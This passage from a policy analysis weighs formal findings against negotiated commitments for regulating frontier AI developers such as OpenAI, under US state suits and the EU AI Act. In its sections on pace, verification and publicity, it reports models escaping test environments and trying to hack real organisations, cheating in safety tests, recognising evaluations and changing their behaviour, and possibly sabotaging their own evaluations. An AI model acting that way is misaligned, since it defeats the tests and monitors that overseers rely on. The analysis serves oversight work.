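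A party that asks for such an order usually has to prove that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that Florida does not have to, because it is enforcing a statute that expressly allows injunctions, and that it only needs to show that it will probably win the case. If the judge agrees, Florida would have to meet a lower standard than the European Commission, which can order interim measures in a competition case only if there is a risk of irreparable damage.

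The request to stop development is much harder to grant than the one about minors. OpenAI could restrict accounts in Florida, but it develops the same models for users everywhere, so an order from one state court would affect users worldwide. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and what a model must do to win approval. The judge in the Dutch case over Grok had a simpler task because the prohibited images were easy to describe.

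OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). This reply may have made the request look less urgent, but the pause ended three days after Uthmeier filed. The court does not appear to have ruled on his motion by early December.

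Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Some also want it to delete personal information they say it collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

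These cases mainly concern conversations with ChatGPT. The states allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also cite the cybersecurity incidents as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk. OpenAI answered that no system is perfect, that it had introduced protections for different ages, and that it would keep improving them.

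One demand does apply to frontier development. The states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment. A judge could order OpenAI to carry out specified checks, but would find it much harder to decide whether a model's values were acceptable.

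| Authority or plaintiff | Action | Legal basis | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Lawsuit of 1 June; injunction request of 28 September | Consumer protection and common law | No ruling on the request reported |
| EU AI Office | Information requests, announced in October | AI Act | No finding or commitments announced |
| Eight states | Separate lawsuits of 14 October | Consumer protection and public nuisance | No rulings or settlements reported |
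| Four nonprofits | Lawsuit in November against five developers | California's Unfair Competition Law | No ruling reported |
| California | Lawsuit of 16 November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | No ruling or settlement reported |

OpenAI faces similar accusations in at least ten state courts. If it had a 30 percent chance of losing each of the eight cases filed in October, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of losing at least one would be 94 percent. The real figure would be lower because the judges will hear much of the same evidence, but OpenAI could win most of the cases and still receive a damaging finding.

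Such a finding could also help private plaintiffs, who have filed more than 30 lawsuits over a single mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, therefore has strong reasons to seek one settlement with all the states. But the states may want different terms. California's case is about how OpenAI tests unreleased models, while the eight other states mostly want changes to a product already in use.

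## Whether the earlier patterns hold for frontier AI developers

No regulator has yet issued a formal violation finding against a frontier developer, or reached a settlement with one, over how it builds and tests its models. The best evidence therefore comes from other industries, and it applies to AI only if the same conditions hold. Some clearly differ, since a paper mill discharges the same kinds of waste for decades, while OpenAI replaces its leading model every few months.

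### Pace

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had examined three successors, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, the fourth successor in about seven months.

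| Case | Outcome | Months | New models in that time at OpenAI's 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Interim order, until service returned | 1 | Less than 1 |
| TikTok Lite | Commitments | 3.5 | 2 |
| X | Finding | 23.5 | 13 |
| Meta: reporting and complaints | Commitments | 31 | 18 |
| Amazon, from the complaint | Finding | 36.5 | 21 |
| Tesla's marketing in California | Finding | 55 | 31 |

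Some of these models were modest updates. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even the gap between whole-numbered versions was only about 13 months, shorter than any contested case in the table.

A regulator that spent two years proving that GPT-5.4 lacked a safeguard would be ordering changes to a model that few people still used. In the timing example, the product stayed in use for 60 months, so even a slow formal case could prevent plenty of harm. Negotiated commitments about a single model can also come too late, since Meta's took longer than the finding against X. The pace at which models are replaced is therefore a reason not to tie remedies to one model, whether they come from a formal finding or a settlement.

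An order can instead cover what a company does with every model. Google's consent order arose from Buzz but covered its privacy statements in general, so the FTC could enforce it in the Safari browser case. Bonta is asking for a similarly broad order on how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order is hard to word. A requirement to run a named test becomes useless once every model passes it, and a promise to "test responsibly" would be as hard to enforce as AliExpress's vague commitments. An order would be more durable if its duties didn't depend on which model the company is testing. For example, it might forbid any model under test from connecting to an outside network without a named employee's approval, and require the developer to keep the connection records and report any escape within 72 hours.

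Correction also depends on how the model was released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, much as TikTok switched off its rewards programme. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, it cannot recall their copies. A finding or settlement after the release cannot fully correct an unsafe model in that case, so the regulator would have to act before the release.

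### Verification

Officials could check whether Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" by reading its website. It is harder to check whether an AI developer has kept a promise to test models in an isolated environment, because outsiders cannot see the servers involved. The regulator could test the finished model instead, but such tests are becoming weaker evidence.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology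 outlet 凤凰网科技.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator thinks, before testing a model, that there is a 50 percent chance that the developer has fixed a dangerous behaviour. A fixed model passes 95 percent of the time. An unfixed model always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 20 percent of the time if it doesn't.

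| How often an unfixed model recognises the test | Chance that an unfixed model passes | Chance that a model that passed is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 83% |
| Half the time | 60% | 61% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 51% |

In the last row, the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass but would still learn something from a failure. When AISI ran hacking tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all five broke the rules in some runs, so models do not always behave well when tested. As with the Reuters test of Grok, proving that a safeguard fails is easier than proving that it works.

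Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warns that models' awareness of testing could undermine the evidence from evaluations, especially from tests for deception. The evaluation systems may also be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

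Regulators therefore need to inspect a developer's systems and records as well as its models. EU officials have unusually strong powers to do this under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for AI Act cases. They can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A US state attorney general can demand documents, but would probably need a court order or a settlement to get this kind of continuing access, which gives the state a practical reason to settle.

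Employees may notice a broken promise before any inspector does. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports about false stamps while prosecutors relied on the company's own account of its progress. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has a channel where people who work with model developers can report violations and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.

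### Few companies and a small regulator

Shimshack and Ward found that most of the benefit of fining a paper mill came from deterring other mills in the state. There are far fewer leading AI developers to deter. If a finding led every other company to avoid one violation, it would prevent 216 violations among 217 mills but only five among six developers. Each of those five could be much more serious, though, and the developers follow one another's troubles closely. Deterring others therefore matters less than it did for the mills, but it still matters, especially since smaller companies are also subject to the AI Act. More than 30 of them received requests about copyright and training data in August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

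Bargaining with each company matters more because the same few developers will deal with the same officials over one model after another. The officials also depend on what the companies choose to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An office that values such briefings may hesitate to accuse the companies that provide them. The office's first agreement is also likely to become a reference point for later ones, because developers are unlikely to accept stricter terms than a competitor received. The office therefore has reason to put more work into that agreement than the case alone would justify.

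*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more staff. Fiss worried about plaintiffs who could not afford a long case, and an office of this size facing Alphabet or Microsoft is closer to that position than the US government was against AT&T.

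Most of the leading developers are also American, so EU enforcement against them carries a political risk that CPSC did not face in its case against Amazon. After the Commission announced fines of €890 million for Google under another digital law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The threat could make officials more cautious about both violation findings and settlements, but fines for American companies are the most likely to provoke a response.

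### Penalties

According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the maximum fine under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That implies a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Time in which a company of that size earns it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per violation under California's SB 53 | $1 million | Less than 2 minutes |
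| EU fine against X | €120 million | 3.5 hours |
| EU fines against Google, July 2026 | €890 million | 26 hours |
| Maximum under the AI Act | €9 billion | 11 days |

SB 53's penalty could still trouble a small company, but the law's main duties apply only to the largest developers. The AI Act's maximum penalty rises with turnover, and is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. That is enough to matter to developers of any size, if they believe the Commission might come close to the maximum. Google changed how it displays search results in September, about two months after its fines, so a large company can respond quickly to a penalty worth roughly a day's revenue, though Google may also have feared another fine.

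An order to stop using a system would often cost a developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a one-time penalty. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its payments did, which supports his view. A frontier developer kept out of the EU market for a month could also permanently lose customers to competitors.

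### Publicity and security

US bank regulators intervened earlier once Congress required them to publish their orders. The AI Office has begun with much less publicity. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. The Commission has not officially named the companies that received the safety questions. Other developers and customers can learn little from a request when they do not know who received it or why.

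Officials have a better reason for secrecy with frontier AI developers than they had with banks. A detailed account of how a model escaped a test environment might help someone attack the same software elsewhere. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to protect the security of models during its proceedings and to strengthen rights of defence.

But an organisation can usually publish some details without publishing everything. In late July AISI itself lost control of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which tried to hack real people and organisations during its tests. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that AISI published a 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem. AISI had less to lose than a company would, because it did not face a fine or thousands of private claims, but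 its report shows that an organisation can give a detailed account quickly.

A regulator could publish what happened, who was affected and what the developer changed, and hold back the technical method until other developers had closed the same gap. The EU procedure partly allows this. The Commission can make a company justify each redaction and describe in general terms what it removed, and it can disclose confidential information when there is an overriding interest. These rules apply once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, so the public may learn much less from a dialogue that never reaches that stage.

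### Untested rules

Virkkunen says the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle and gives the EU enough tools to deal with out-of-control AI systems, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some lawyers think the exemption for research and testing before release protects the conduct that alarmed her. Because a ruling on this would affect every developer, a first finding would be unusually valuable, but a developer would also fight it hard, and the Commission could not rely on earlier judgments.

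Suppose a regulator values a remedy at 60 points. Under settled law, it has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the ruling adds only 5 points because everyone already knows the rule, so the case is worth 58.5 points on average. Under a new law, the chance of winning is 50 percent, but a ruling that guides the whole industry adds 60 points, so the case is worth slightly more, at 60. If a defeat would lead other developers to drop safeguards worth 40 points, the average under the new law falls to 40, and a negotiated commitment worth 45 would be the better choice.

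The Commission could reduce this risk by choosing its first case carefully. If a developer obstructed an investigation, for instance, the Commission could fine it without deciding how far the testing exemption extends. Developers would learn little about safe testing from such a finding, but they would see that the Commission is willing to fine them.

The developer also takes a risk in court because, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as cancel or reduce it.

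### The case for starting with findings

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the safety organisation SaferAI, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the rules are applied for years. She wants the AI Office to use its powers early and concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. SaferAI was among the organisations behind a July letter to the Commission. Soares reports that the letter argued the rules would be credible only if officials imposed penalties when warranted. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

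Russell also joined a November letter from three civil society groups to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Both letters call for the use of formal powers without opposing binding commitments, and a finding would be the most convincing evidence that the Commission is prepared to use those powers.

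Their argument fits the bargaining model. A developer that does not expect a finding will offer little to avoid one. If the AI Office settles its first five cases, the sixth company has no evidence that the office can win one. Developers would also learn from early findings what the Act requires while they are still designing their safety procedures, and the public would get an official account of the July incidents to compare with OpenAI's own.

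The weakness is that a final decision would probably take longer than Touzet's six months, which end in early February 2027. Even the finding against Temu under the Digital Services Act took 19 months. Preliminary findings are more realistic, since the Commission issued its first ones against X after seven months, and they would make the threat more credible without a final decision. The procedure for AI Act cases lets the Commission set a reply deadline as short as 21 days, but a shorter deadline would have saved little time in the X case, because more than half of its two years came after X had replied.

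### The case for starting with binding commitments

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where these are not enough. The dialogues are not binding, so they are weaker than the binding commitments that Article 93 allows. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, makes a better case for negotiation, arguing that binding commitments could become a powerful tool if the Commission uses them early and transparently, because they could produce real changes without years of litigation. He warns that if the first dialogues bring only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Commission's AI Office does not want a confrontation.

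Several features of frontier AI favor negotiated settlements. A commitment agreed within three or four months could change how a developer tests its next model or two, while a formal finding might arrive a dozen models later. Negotiation also lets the regulator draw on the developer's engineers, who know the systems far better than it does. A settlement can cover research and internal testing, even if a court would later decide that the AI Act does not. And an office that lacks the staff to litigate against every developer could still negotiate with all of them.

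The orders that Facebook and Boeing broke are evidence against this. Both companies had made detailed promises, and the people checking them relied too much on what the companies reported. AI developers' promises are at least as hard to check. Christoph also wrote in May, before the July incidents, and what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed since is a poor start for an approach that relies on candour. The Commission judged their documents insufficient and had to ask both companies for more detail about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

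Christoph's own comparison with the Digital Services Act is also less reassuring than it looks. He notes that none of the early cases ended in a fine during the first year, but thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission open investigations. If he is right, much of the law's early effect came from the threat of formal action, before any company offered commitments.

### Combining the two

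Under the new procedure, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must have prima facie evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. In the cases of Cruise, ChatGPT in Italy and TikTok Lite, an interim measure or the threat of one changed the service within weeks. A developer might challenge this power because it appears in the procedural regulation and not in the AI Act's articles on fines and corrective measures. The power would also do little about a model that the developer uses only internally.

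Once the immediate danger is contained, the developer could offer commitments together with an agreed statement of facts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), 26 US attorneys general have asked Congress for something similar, a national system of incident reports with public findings. The developer could agree that its model reached another organisation's servers on a certain date without agreeing that this broke the law. It would still resist, because private plaintiffs could use the facts against it. The regulator might have to offer a lower fine in return, as the Commission does in competition cases when companies admit an infringement.

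Recent US settlements over other products show how to build in checks:

- The laboratory company Labcorp agreed with 43 attorneys general to hire an outside assessor to review how it manages the risks from its vendors, after a data breach at a debt collector.
- The baby food maker Plum Organics agreed with Texas to test its products for heavy metals and publish the results, which parents can search by lot number.

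An AI developer could likewise publish which safety tests each version of a model took, who ran them and what they found. Because models often suspect they are being tested, the auditor should also examine the developer's logs and network controls. The regulator should choose the auditor, since PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective during a period when, according to later accusations, the company was breaking its order. The EU procedure already tells the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous year. Auditors will also need AI of their own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three people who reviewed a major incident with AI agents this year, said there was too much data to understand without AI, according to Inc. Russia.

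The penalty for breaking the agreement should be fixed in advance and large enough to remove the profit from doing so:

penalty > gain from the breach ÷ chance of detection

If a developer could earn €50 million by skipping a month of safety work, and the auditor would catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed €100 million to deter this. The Dutch order against Grok, capped at €10 million for each company, would be far too weak. The EU procedure lets the Commission reopen its proceedings when a developer breaks binding commitments, a power that Article 93 did not spell out. But reopening a case imposes no penalty, and the Commission might still have to prove the original violation. A US state could probably avoid this problem by writing the penalty amounts into a court-approved settlement.

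The regulator could also keep one part of the case open, as the Commission did with AliExpress. With a frontier developer, the Commission could first secure isolated testing and outside audits, then seek a ruling on whether the AI Act covers tests run before a model's release. The Act seems to allow this, because the Commission takes commitments into account when it sets a fine. The developer would have less reason to settle if it still faced a finding. The Commission could reduce that problem by promising that the remaining case would be about what the law means and would carry only a small fine.
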